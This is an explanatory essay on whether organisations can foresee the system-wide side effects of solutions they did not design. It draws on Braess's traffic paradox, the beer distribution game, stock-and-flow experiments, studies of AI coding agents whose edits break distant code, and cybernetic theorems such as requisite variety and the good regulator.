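# Whether organisations can assess the system-wide effects of solutions they did not design

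## What does it mean to assess a solution's effects on a whole system?

A solution is any change proposed to solve a problem, such as a software patch, a design, a policy or a new procedure. Assessing its effects on a whole system means working out what it will do outside the part its makers set out to change. These system-wide effects often appear later and come about through other parts of the system.

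Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software that fits more operations into each day. The software works, but patients now leave the operating theatres faster than the recovery ward can send them home. The ward fills up, the emergency department has nowhere to move its own patients, and ambulances queue outside, even though the ambulance service never saw the software.

Whoever approves such a purchase must judge whether the solution does what the hospital asked for and how it affects everything connected to it. The hospital can check the product against a specification for the first judgement, but it has no equivalent document for the second, because nobody has a complete list of what an operating theatre affects.

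Software makes the difference easy to see, because programmers can rerun all their old tests after every change. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system for producing practice tasks for coding agents (AI programs that edit software on request). It includes small edits that break something distant parts of a program relied on, such as the order of results or a default value, so the failure surfaces far from the edit. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reports a real case. An agent changed parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for recurring computer jobs, and the change passed the tests for its own task and the next one. At a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed, in code unrelated to that task. The agent solved the same task when it built on the human developers' earlier patches instead.

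*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured this on a larger scale, with 280 chains of 20 requests in which each request started from the code left by the previous one. Ten agents completed on average 95% of individual requests and 51% of the chains. Much of that fall is expected, because an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete all 20 only about 36% of the time. A more direct sign of system-wide effects is that in 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, work on a later request broke a test that had passed before, usually one from the agent's own earlier work.

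### Some terms

A socio-technical system is one whose behaviour depends on people, rules and machines acting on one another. At a supermarket checkout, for example, the speed of the queue depends on the scanners, the cashier, the rule about checking ages for alcohol, and how many customers choose the self-service tills.

A feedback loop is a chain of causes and effects that leads back to its start, so a change reinforces or counteracts itself. For example, guests at a noisy party raise their voices to be heard, which makes the room louder, so they raise them further. A delay is the time between an action and its effect. For example, someone under a cold shower turns up the hot tap, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded when the hot water arrives.

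A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. The pile in a laundry basket is a stock. It grows whenever the household dirties clothes faster than it washes them, even if the washing machine runs all day.

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what an action will do. People who come home to a cold house and set the thermostat to 30 degrees to warm the rooms faster are treating it like a tap that releases more heat the further it is turned. An ordinary thermostat only switches the boiler on and off, so a higher setting makes the boiler run for longer at the same rate. Experimenters have also tested how accurate the mental models of people who run organisations are.

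Verification means checking that a solution meets a stated requirement. Validation means checking that a requirement or a model matches what matters in the real system. A joiner verifies a wardrobe by measuring it to confirm that it is two metres tall, as ordered, and validates the ordered height by checking whether a wardrobe that tall will go up the customer's stairs. Verification misses most system-wide effects because a requirement covers only what its author thought to mention.

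### Braess's paradox

A road network clearly shows that a solution can do exactly what its designers promised and still leave everybody worse off. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published this result in 1968, and Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated it into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In his original example, the solution lengthens the trip from 83 units of time to 92. The rounder figures below come from the University of Toronto course *Social and Information Networks* (2022), which follows the textbook treatment by Easley and Kleinberg (2012) in *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*.

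Every morning 4,000 people drive from A to B. One route goes through C and the other through D. The stretches from A to C and from D to B are narrow, and each takes x/100 minutes, where x is the number of cars on it. The stretches from C to B and from A to D are wide and take 45 minutes whatever the traffic. The drivers split evenly, 2,000 to a route, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. No driver gains by switching, because the other route would then have 2,001 cars and take 65.01 minutes.

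Now the city opens a link from C to D with a travel time of effectively zero. The first driver to take A–C–D–B needs 20 + 0 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes and saves almost 25. Others follow, and the new route stays faster than the old ones however many drivers use it. Going from A to D through C takes at most 4,000/100 = 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the direct road, and the same is true of going from C to B through D. So all 4,000 drivers use both narrow stretches, and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to either of the old routes would need 85.

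The loss comes from delays that drivers cause to others but do not bear themselves. Each car on a narrow stretch delays every other car there by a hundredth of a minute. A driver who gave up the link and went straight from C to B would lose 5 minutes but save the other 3,999 drivers about 40 minutes in total. No driver has made a mistake, and an engineer who inspected the link would find nothing wrong with it.

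Whether the link does harm depends on how many people drive. The same arithmetic, repeated for other numbers of drivers, gives these trip times:

| Drivers | Minutes without the link | Minutes with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

*The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) reports the same pattern for Braess's original network, where the harm appears only in a middle range of demand. The harm also depends on drivers choosing their own routes. If the city could limit the link to 500 of the 4,000 drivers, those 500 would each take 45 minutes and the rest 67.5, and total driving time would fall slightly below its level before the link opened.

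People do not seem to learn to avoid the worse outcome. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (2009), Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues paid participants according to the routes they chose. With experience, the participants settled on the worse outcome, even though their earnings fell sharply. Evidence from real roads is less rigorous, because nobody could hold the number of drivers constant and many of the accounts come from the popular press. Nagurney and Nagurney recount that Stuttgart added a street to relieve its centre, but congestion worsened, and traffic improved when the city closed the street again. In 1990, New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day, and the expected traffic jam did not occur.

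### What a designer knows and an adopter lacks

The people who design a solution usually know things about it that never reach the people who adopt it. The classic account of this is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), in which the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads and that the program text is secondary. Naur used "theory" in a practical sense taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of an activity can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece corresponds to and why each piece is the way it is, and can see how a new demand would best fit into the existing program.

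Naur's main case was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the full program text, the documentation, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity and made no use of its existing facilities, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

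Naur argues that programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce correct behaviour. This matters to anyone who has to approve a change, because only someone with the theory can tell which of them will damage the program later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which four maintainers of well-known software projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that the projects had accepted. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automated tests. Some rejections were for style and others for damage to other code. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the rejection rate is a poor guide to current models.

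Naur also claimed that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. His two cases, drawn from personal and second-hand experience, are too little evidence for that, and recent writers dispute it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) contradicts Naur outright, arguing that because a coding agent starts every session with no memory of the last one, a program's theory must be kept elsewhere, mainly in the code, which people can inspect and run. Code is a good record of what a program does, but a much poorer record of what its programmers considered and left out, which is where system-wide effects tend to come from.

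The designer's knowledge is also limited. A firm that writes scheduling software understands the software, and the hospital's ward managers understand how patients get discharged. But the queue of ambulances results from an interaction between the two that nobody may understand.

### Intellectual debt

Naur assumed that somebody held the theory. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, considered the case in which nobody does. People take on intellectual debt when they accept answers that work without finding out why they work. Medicine has long relied on such answers. Zittrain noted in a 2022 chapter with the same title that aspirin dates from 1897, but the explanation of how it works dates only from 1995. Machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data without anyone writing down the rules, creates the same kind of debt in many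 other fields.

Zittrain did not object in general to using solutions without knowing how they work, and said only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. The problem grows with the number of unexplained solutions in use at once, because they might interact. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. Zittrain observed that, in practice, drug interactions are discovered once the drugs are on the market and patients are harmed.

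Debt of this sort can build up even between parts that are well understood, "in the interstices where systems bump into each other", as Zittrain puts it. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that an unremarkable used book on fly genetics was on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller was setting its price at 99.83% of a competitor's, to be the cheapest. The competitor, who probably had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, was charging 127.059% of the first seller's price. Each rule made business sense and could be explained in a sentence, but together they formed a reinforcing feedback loop. The loop multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, enough to raise the price of a $50 book above $1.7 million in 44 rounds.

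### What AI changes

Organisations have long adopted solutions from suppliers, consultants and professional experts, and few bank directors could have explained their bank's software. Organisations relied on substitutes for understanding, such as references from other customers and contracts that made the supplier pay for failures. New versions arrived slowly enough for someone to examine them, and there was usually a person to telephone, as group B could telephone group A.

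AI strains several of these arrangements at once. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, produce plausible code so quickly that full human review becomes increasingly costly. The paper adds that generated code can be fluent even when it is based on a misunderstanding, so a reviewer learns less from seeing that the code looks competent.

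Often there is also no human author to ask. An agent can read a change it made last week and explain it, but it has no memory of the alternatives it rejected unless someone kept a record. The difference from human authors is partly one of degree, since organisations can tell agents to write their reasons down, and human authors leave their jobs. Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved, even if the program still ran and gave useful results. A program written by agents can be dead in this sense on the day it goes into service. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey and others call the resulting gap in a team's understanding cognitive debt.

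### Four ways to learn the wider effects

An organisation that did not design a solution can learn about the solution's wider effects by reasoning about them, modelling them, having someone else check them or running a trial. The city in Braess's example could have used any of these methods.

Reasoning means working out the consequences in one's head, using a mental model of the system. A planner who thought about what each driver would do once the link opened, and then about the effect on the narrow stretches, could have foreseen the trouble, although most people's mental model of a road network includes the belief that more roads help. Modelling means making the mental model explicit, for example as equations or a simulation, and using it to work out the solution's effects. Judging a proposal by the result is known as model-based oversight. It would have given the city the 80-minute figure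 in advance, if somebody had counted the drivers correctly.

Delegated checking gives the work to another party, such as a consultant, a regulator, an AI system or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its value depends on what that party is asked. If the city had hired a consultant to confirm that the link was fast, the consultant would have confirmed it. A trial introduces the solution in one place or for a limited time so that its effects can be observed. If the city had tried the link on a quiet morning with 2,000 drivers, it would have seen the trip fall from 55 minutes to 40.

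## How accurate are leaders' mental models of the systems they run?

Leaders who judge a proposal by reasoning about it depend on their mental model of the system it would affect. Most researchers have tested such models indirectly, by putting people in charge of a small artificial system, such as a supply chain or a town, and comparing their results with what a more consistent manager would have achieved. A few have asked working managers about their own firms and checked the answers against records.

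### The beer distribution game

MIT developed the beer distribution game to teach management students about economic dynamics. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week a player receives an order from the next business down the chain, ships what stock allows and orders more from the next business up. Orders and deliveries take time, so a player waits three or four weeks for beer, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs the player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

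John Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 games played by 44 people, including MIT students, executives on short courses and senior executives of a large computer company. The public bought four cases of beer a week until week 5, when purchases rose to eight and stayed there. Although nothing else disturbed the system, the players' orders swung up and down, and the swings grew at each step away from the public. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what the public was buying. Most players ran up a large backlog, then a large surplus when all the beer they had ordered arrived. The average team's costs were ten times the benchmark.

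The benchmark was the cost of following a simple ordering rule with the best possible settings, using only the information that the players had. The rule is:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

Here a is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and b is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders, and it described them fairly well, explaining 71% of their variation on average. Costs are lowest when a and b both equal 1. The players' average b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 took more than two thirds of the beer on order into account.

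The effect of giving little weight to beer already on order (a low b) is easiest to see at the factory, where new beer took three weeks to arrive. One factory manager corrected 65% of any shortfall each week and ignored everything already on order. At that rate, a player who is 20 cases short orders 13 extra cases in each of three weeks, 39 in all, before the first of them arrives. This manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. A factory manager on another team, who counted everything on order, received orders that varied even more than those the first manager received, but placed orders that varied less than the ones coming in.

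After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Many were shocked to see the real figures, and some did not believe them. When asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. This mistake matters more than the costs, because people who blame customers for a swing they produced themselves will spend their effort on forecasting and keep the ordering habits that caused it.

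The tenfold figure comes from a benchmark that assumes all four players follow the best rule, but a sensible player with three erratic teammates would still have had high costs. Sterman also discarded most of the 48 games he had collected because of bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to be the worst ones, so the remaining sample slightly overstates how well the players did.

A more serious objection is that players of the game lack most of what real managers rely on, such as advisers, records, time to think and a telephone. Sterman accepted that managers do not forget what they have ordered. He argued that the same error can arise across a whole industry, because each firm knows its own plans but not its competitors'. Commercial construction, for example, has long delays and frequent gluts. On this account, the error comes from missing information as much as from poor reasoning,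 and it could also happen inside a single organisation. Three hospital departments could each buy software that sends a few more patients to the same recovery ward, and each could be right that the ward can cope with its own extra patients, even if the ward cannot cope with the total.

### Stocks and flows

The beer game is complicated enough that its players can say they were overloaded. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) removed almost all of that complexity in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* They showed people a graph covering half an hour at a department store, with one line for the number of people entering each minute and another for the number leaving. They asked when the most people entered, when the most left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people.

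The number of people in the store is a stock. It peaks at minute 13, where the lines for arrivals and departures cross and departures begin to exceed arrivals. Finding the peak takes no arithmetic. The store is emptiest at the end because the area between the lines after minute 13 is twice the area between them before it.

The researchers put these questions to 173 graduate students, nearly all at MIT, who had all taken calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and left, so they could read the graph. Only 44% could say when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for the fullest minute was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the widest margin. People who gave that answer had confused when the store was filling fastest with when it was fullest.

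Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock rises and falls in step with its flows. To test it, they gave 282 other students graphs of people entering and leaving a store and asked them to draw the number inside. Only 54% drew the right shape, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of a flow. A crowded hospital ward starts emptying only when patients leave faster than they arrive, but a manager who relied on the heuristic would expect it to start emptying as soon as the operating theatres slowed down.

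The researchers then tried to eliminate the error. The table gives the share of people who answered the two questions about the stock correctly.

| Version of the task | People | Fullest | Emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIT graduate students** | | | |
| Original 30-minute graph | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| Simpler 12-minute graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| The same data as bars | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| The same data as a table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
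| The same data in sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| **Carnegie Mellon undergraduates** | | | |
| People in a store | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| Water in a bathtub | 13 | 23% | 31% |
| Distance between two cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| **George Mason undergraduates** | | | |
| No incentive | 37 | 19% | 22% |
| Incentive, first attempt | 32 | 16% | 13% |

As an incentive, students could leave once they had answered everything correctly, while the others had to keep trying for up to an hour. After each attempt they learned which answers were wrong. By the sixth attempt just over 80% had answered each of the stock questions correctly, but a few never did.

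Some of these comparisons are weak because the groups who read about bathtubs and cars were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a real improvement. The bar graph may also have helped a little. *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (Cronin and Gonzalez, 2007) reports an earlier, larger test with 81 students. Some of them saw money entering and leaving a bank account instead of people in a store, and some were told that the researchers would inspect their answers and compare them with those from other leading universities. Neither change made a measurable difference.

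Cronin and colleagues asked 37 students to imagine an empty store that ten people enter and five leave every minute, and to write down how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* disputes the conclusion that people do not understand accumulation, arguing that tasks built on graphs may have hidden what participants understood. The version of the task written in sentences does not fully answer this objection, because it still listed 24 numbers minute by minute, which encourages people to look for the largest one. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports an experiment with 400 people that found the error again, but also identified several factors that influenced the answers.

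The dispute matters less to organisations than to psychologists. If people struggle to work out a backlog from arrivals and departures, an organisation can plot the backlog directly in its reports, whatever the cause of the difficulty. This helps only with stocks that somebody already measures, and the wider effects of a new solution often build up in places that nobody is measuring yet.

### Feedback and delay

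Solutions do much of their unexpected harm through feedback loops and delays, and experimenters have varied both to see which causes more problems. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked MIT students to keep an inventory on target while sales varied. In some trials, the students' own production decisions pushed sales up or down, either at once or after two or four periods. Nine students completed all 13 trials. Diehl scored each trial by dividing the lowest possible cost by the actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. The average score was 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, about 0.61 with a moderate effect and 0.48 with a strong one. The length of the delay made no measurable difference.

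In a later, fuller experiment, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), Diehl and Sterman found that people performed worse when feedback was stronger or delays were longer. In the harder conditions, many participants did worse than a rule that made no adjustments.

Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, found almost the reverse of Diehl's early result. Their 24 engineering students also managed an inventory. Feedback did not make them perform worse, but delay did, even after the researchers allowed for the damage that no player could have avoided.

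The designs differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Diehl told the students how long each delay was, and the longest took up 4 of 30 periods. Özgün and Barlas told theirs only that a delay existed, and it could last up to 11 of 40 days. The feedback loop in their game also weakened as the inventory approached its target, so careful players hardly encountered it. If this explanation is right, people can cope with a delay when they know its length. Someone who adopts a solution designed elsewhere seldom knows how long its side effects will take to appear.

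Knowing that a system contains feedback and delays does not seem to be enough to manage it effectively. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002) had participants record the reasons for their decisions. The participants were aware of the complicating factors but could not deal with them effectively, whether they saw their results as graphs or as tables. A board paper with a paragraph on "possible knock-on effects" may likewise reflect awareness of those effects without the ability to deal with them.

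Organisations probably can't solve the problem by picking the right people. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 experiments from 1978 to 1997, found no single measure of people's thinking or learning style that explained how well they did. Task complexity predicted performance much more consistently.

### Dörner's simulated towns and countries

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues gave people far more freedom. They built computer simulations of a developing country, a small town and various businesses, and put volunteers in charge. *Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) describes the best known, a town called Lohhausen. The simulation had more than 2,000 variables, and each participant served as mayor for ten simulated years.

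Dörner recounted the results for general readers in *The Logic of Failure* (1996). In the developing-country simulation, participants typically improved medical care and the food supply, and life got better for some years. The population then outgrew the food supply, and many runs ended in famine. Each measure had done what the participant wanted, but together they had increased the population, which hardly anyone was watching.

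In Lohhausen, the successful mayors asked why things happened more often and treated their ideas as guesses to test. The unsuccessful ones tended to accept their first explanation. Some switched problems whenever a new one came up, and others focused on a single project while the rest of the town declined.

These studies describe how people go wrong better than they measure how often. A town has no single correct outcome, so any score depends on what the experimenter values. Early studies also found only weak links between intelligence and success, which seemed to suggest that managing a complex system took a separate skill. *The Impact of Symmetry* attributes the weak links to flaws in the early simulations and to unreliable scores. Researchers found moderate to strong links when they used better-designed simulations. Able people do seem to have an advantage, but the MIT students' answers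 about the department store show that they can still get a lot wrong.

### What managers know about their own firms

Managers have years to learn about the systems they run, unlike laboratory participants, who have about an hour. *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* (John Mezias and William Starbuck, 2003) compared managers' answers to factual questions about their own businesses and industries, such as how sales had changed, with objective data. Many of the answers were very inaccurate, and managers with sales experience were no more accurate about sales than other managers.

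Mezias and Starbuck did not conclude that the firms were badly run. Managers can often work with a poor estimate because they act in small steps, see what happens and adjust. Few everyday decisions depend on knowing the exact level of sales. The study tested knowledge of facts, and a manager can forget last year's figures but still understand what drives them.

This defence works for a familiar system that responds quickly. It is much weaker for a new solution whose effects appear late and in another department, because the manager who chose it may never see the results needed to correct a mistake. Players in the beer game misread the cause even though they received new figures every week.

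### How much accuracy is enough?

An incomplete mental model can still be useful. In the beer game, the benchmark rule used only local information, with no description of the whole supply chain, yet its costs were a tenth of the players'. Sterman also found that replacing the players with rules fitted to their own behaviour, faults included, cut costs by about 5%, because the rules were more consistent from week to week. The main thing missing from the players' thinking was the beer they had already ordered but not yet received.

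In *Mental Models, Decision Rules, and Performance Heterogeneity* (2011), Michael Shayne Gary and Robert Wood had business students manage a simulated product launch and tested how well they understood cause and effect in the simulation. Students with more accurate mental models made better decisions and earned more. Understanding the key principles of the business was enough, even without an accurate model of the whole. Gary and Wood measured the students' understanding rather than assigning it at random, so some of the link between understanding and performance may reflect general ability.

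This is encouraging for leaders, who could never know everything about their organisations. But the key principles of a business are those that have mattered so far, and a new solution can change which ones matter. In Braess's road network, a planner could manage by knowing which roads get congested before the link opened. After that, the number of drivers using both narrow stretches began to matter. Partial knowledge is enough only if it covers the part of the system that the solution will disturb, and a leader may not be able to tell whether it does.

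### Overrating one's own understanding

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a cylinder lock and a helicopter. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a specific question about the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock.

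Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge. People were fairly accurate when they rated how well they knew countries' capitals, film plots or recipes. This is probably because people find out at once whether they can name a capital, but can use a lock all their lives without having to explain how it works. The illusion was also stronger for devices with many visible parts, which suggests that people mistake seeing or naming the parts for knowing how they work together.

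Most of the participants were students, and a lock is much simpler than a company. Still, leaders are in a similar position with their organisations. They can name the departments, have seen the charts and use the results every day, but they rarely have to explain step by step how a change in one department affects another.

The experiment also suggests an easy check. Before approving a scheduling system, a hospital's directors could each write down what happens to a patient between the end of an operation and the journey home, and who has to act at each stage. This would make gaps in their explanations easier to see, though the explanations might still be wrong.

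### Practice, training and advice

People do not reliably learn to manage a system from experience alone. Diehl's students improved over their 13 trials, and so did Özgün and Barlas's players. But Özgün and Barlas also had everyone play the simplest version of the game at the beginning and end. Players who had practised with feedback or uneven responses did better the second time, while those who had practised with delays did not, even though delays had hurt performance most.

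People learn more when they can see how their decisions produced the result. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993), participants managed simulated software projects. The group that performed best received cognitive feedback, which is information about how the parts of the task relate to one another and to the participants' own decisions. The group that received guidance in advance came second. In earlier studies, showing people only the outcomes, as most organisations do with their managers, had not improved performance.

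Formal training can correct specific errors. Sterman later tested MIT students before and after a short introductory course in system dynamics, a method that represents organisations as stocks, flows and feedback loops. They became better at questions about accumulation and used the correlation heuristic less. But the students had just spent weeks on this kind of problem and knew from the setting what sort of answer to look for, whereas a manager reading a proposal for new software has no such hint. There is much less evidence that a course can teach the harder skill of noticing that a proposal about operating theatres would also affect the number of patients in a ward. Some practitioners train managers by having them build a model of their own organisation together, which also gives the group something to check the proposal against.

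Leaders can now also ask an AI system what they have missed. It can list possible side effects in seconds, and may draw on more knowledge of hospital wards than anyone on a software firm's board has. This does not necessarily improve the leaders' own judgement. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. Half then discussed the question with colleagues and half consulted ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their forecast. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse than those of the discussion group. One share price over one month is thin evidence, and models have improved greatly since. The finding about discussion may hold up better, because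 colleagues who disagree give a person a reason to doubt their first answer.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes, Steeven Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison group without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. AI advice can improve an answer and still leave the person who approves it with a less accurate idea of how reliable it is. This adds to the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

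## Must decision-makers understand a solution in order to judge it?

Leaders' mental models are often incomplete, so it matters how much they need to understand to judge a solution. People often cite two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations, as proof that nobody can manage a system they do not understand. The opposing argument comes from computer science, where a person can often check an answer that they could never have found.

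### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described control as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The world moves first, by producing a disturbance. The regulator, which may be a person or a machine, sees the disturbance and chooses a response. A table gives the outcome for each combination. Ashby used "variety" for the number of distinct possibilities, and proved that if there are r disturbances and c responses, then

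number of distinct outcomes ≥ r / c

If variety is measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, and the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. The law holds if no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

Suppose a photographer faces eight levels of light and wants every picture to be equally bright. The camera has two settings, one that leaves the light unchanged and one that cuts it by four levels. The photographer uses the first for levels 1 to 4 and the second for levels 5 to 8, which reduces those to levels 1 to 4. The pictures still have 8/2 = 4 different levels of brightness. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the remaining variety is 3 − 1 = 2. No other plan can do better, because each setting produces a given brightness from only one level of light. Two settings can therefore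 produce it from at most two levels, so eight levels of light result in at least four levels of brightness. The photographer would need eight settings to make every picture equally bright.

The condition often fails in real systems, which makes control easier. Ashby allowed for this in his formula, where the minimum falls to r/(k × c) if each response gives the same outcome for k different disturbances. A hospital ward with ten empty beds copes equally well with one extra patient or five, so its manager does not need a separate response to each. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and gives the example of a bacterium, which survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

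A board that can only approve or reject proposals could keep its organisation stable by rejecting everything, even if the proposals differ in hundreds of ways. Rejection leaves things roughly as they were whatever the proposal was, so the law's condition is not met. The law constrains the organisation after approval, when staff must deal with whatever the solution does and can no longer refuse it.

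Ashby showed that, under the same law, the information a regulator receives limits how much variety it can remove. A manager whose weekly report on a new system is a red, amber or green light can tell only three situations apart, so having fifty possible responses would not help. The law requires the manager to recognise a disturbance and have a suitable response ready, but not to know why it happens.

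### The good regulator theorem

Knowing which response is suitable seems to require a model of the system. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that it does in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They considered a system that can be in various states, each with some probability, and a regulator that chooses an action in each state. The state and the action together determine the outcome. They counted regulation as successful when it minimised the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are.

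Conant and Ashby first proved that the best regulator produces a single outcome in each state of the system. If a regulator sometimes produced outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2 in the same state, it could make the outcomes less spread out by always producing whichever of the two was already more common overall. The best regulator might still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regarded this as needless complexity. Without it, the system's state determines the regulator's action, which is why they called such a regulator a model of the system.

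This is much less than most people mean by a model. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood (2024) points out that the fixed rule could be to take the same action in every state. A guard who always keeps a gate locked and never looks outside could therefore count as a model of the street. Low entropy also does not guarantee a good outcome. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

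John Wentworth is harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calling the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. The proof assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system perfectly, which removes most of the need for a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex.

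Later researchers have tried to rescue the idea. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but those beliefs may be trivial. Control engineers have a stronger result, the internal model principle. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as saying that a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Virgo and colleagues note that this result depends on further assumptions.

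Wentworth's repair is the most useful for organisations because it gives conditions under which a regulator does need a real model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions using information it learned earlier, and it must store as little of that information as possible. It must also be unable to predict which decision it will face, with enough possible decisions that any difference in its beliefs about the system could affect at least one of them. Under these conditions, the most compact thing it can store is an up-to-date estimate of the system's state.

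Real organisations never meet these conditions exactly, but the contrast is helpful. A team that approves the same kind of change every week can rely on a checklist. A hospital board may have to judge scheduling software one month and a new discharge policy the next. It cannot write a checklist for each in advance, so general knowledge of how patients move through the hospital is more useful to it.

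How much decision-makers must understand also depends on when they need to act. An ordinary thermostat needs no model of the weather, because it turns on the heating only after the room has cooled. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and contrast it with acting on the cause, as when a cow in a stream of icy air senses the cold through its skin and produces more heat before its blood has cooled. An organisation that can wait for harm and then correct it can manage with little understanding, provided that the harm is small, visible and reversible. If it wants to prevent the harm, it has to know what causes it.

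### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Suppose a hospital wants to fit 30 operations of different lengths into three theatres so that no theatre runs past six o'clock. There are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, ways to assign the operations. A computer that tried a million a second would need six and a half years to try them all. But if a supplier hands over a finished timetable, a clerk can check it by adding up three columns of figures, without knowing how the supplier found it.

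In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions anyone can check quickly. The evidence that makes the check quick, here the timetable itself, is called a certificate. Good software finds most hospital timetables far faster than it could by trying every combination. But most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no method that solves every case quickly, though nobody has proved it.

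The advantage does not extend to every claim about the timetable. If the supplier reported that no arrangement could finish by six, the clerk would have no timetable to check. One timetable that finished by six would refute the claim, but no known method gives a short proof in every case where the claim is true.

AI systems may show a similar gap. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, a summary of an interview, reports that models are often better at evaluating ideas than at generating them, and recommends separating the two roles. This is a rule of thumb, and it is little help with ideas whose merits are hard to score.

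### Proofs that nobody understands yet

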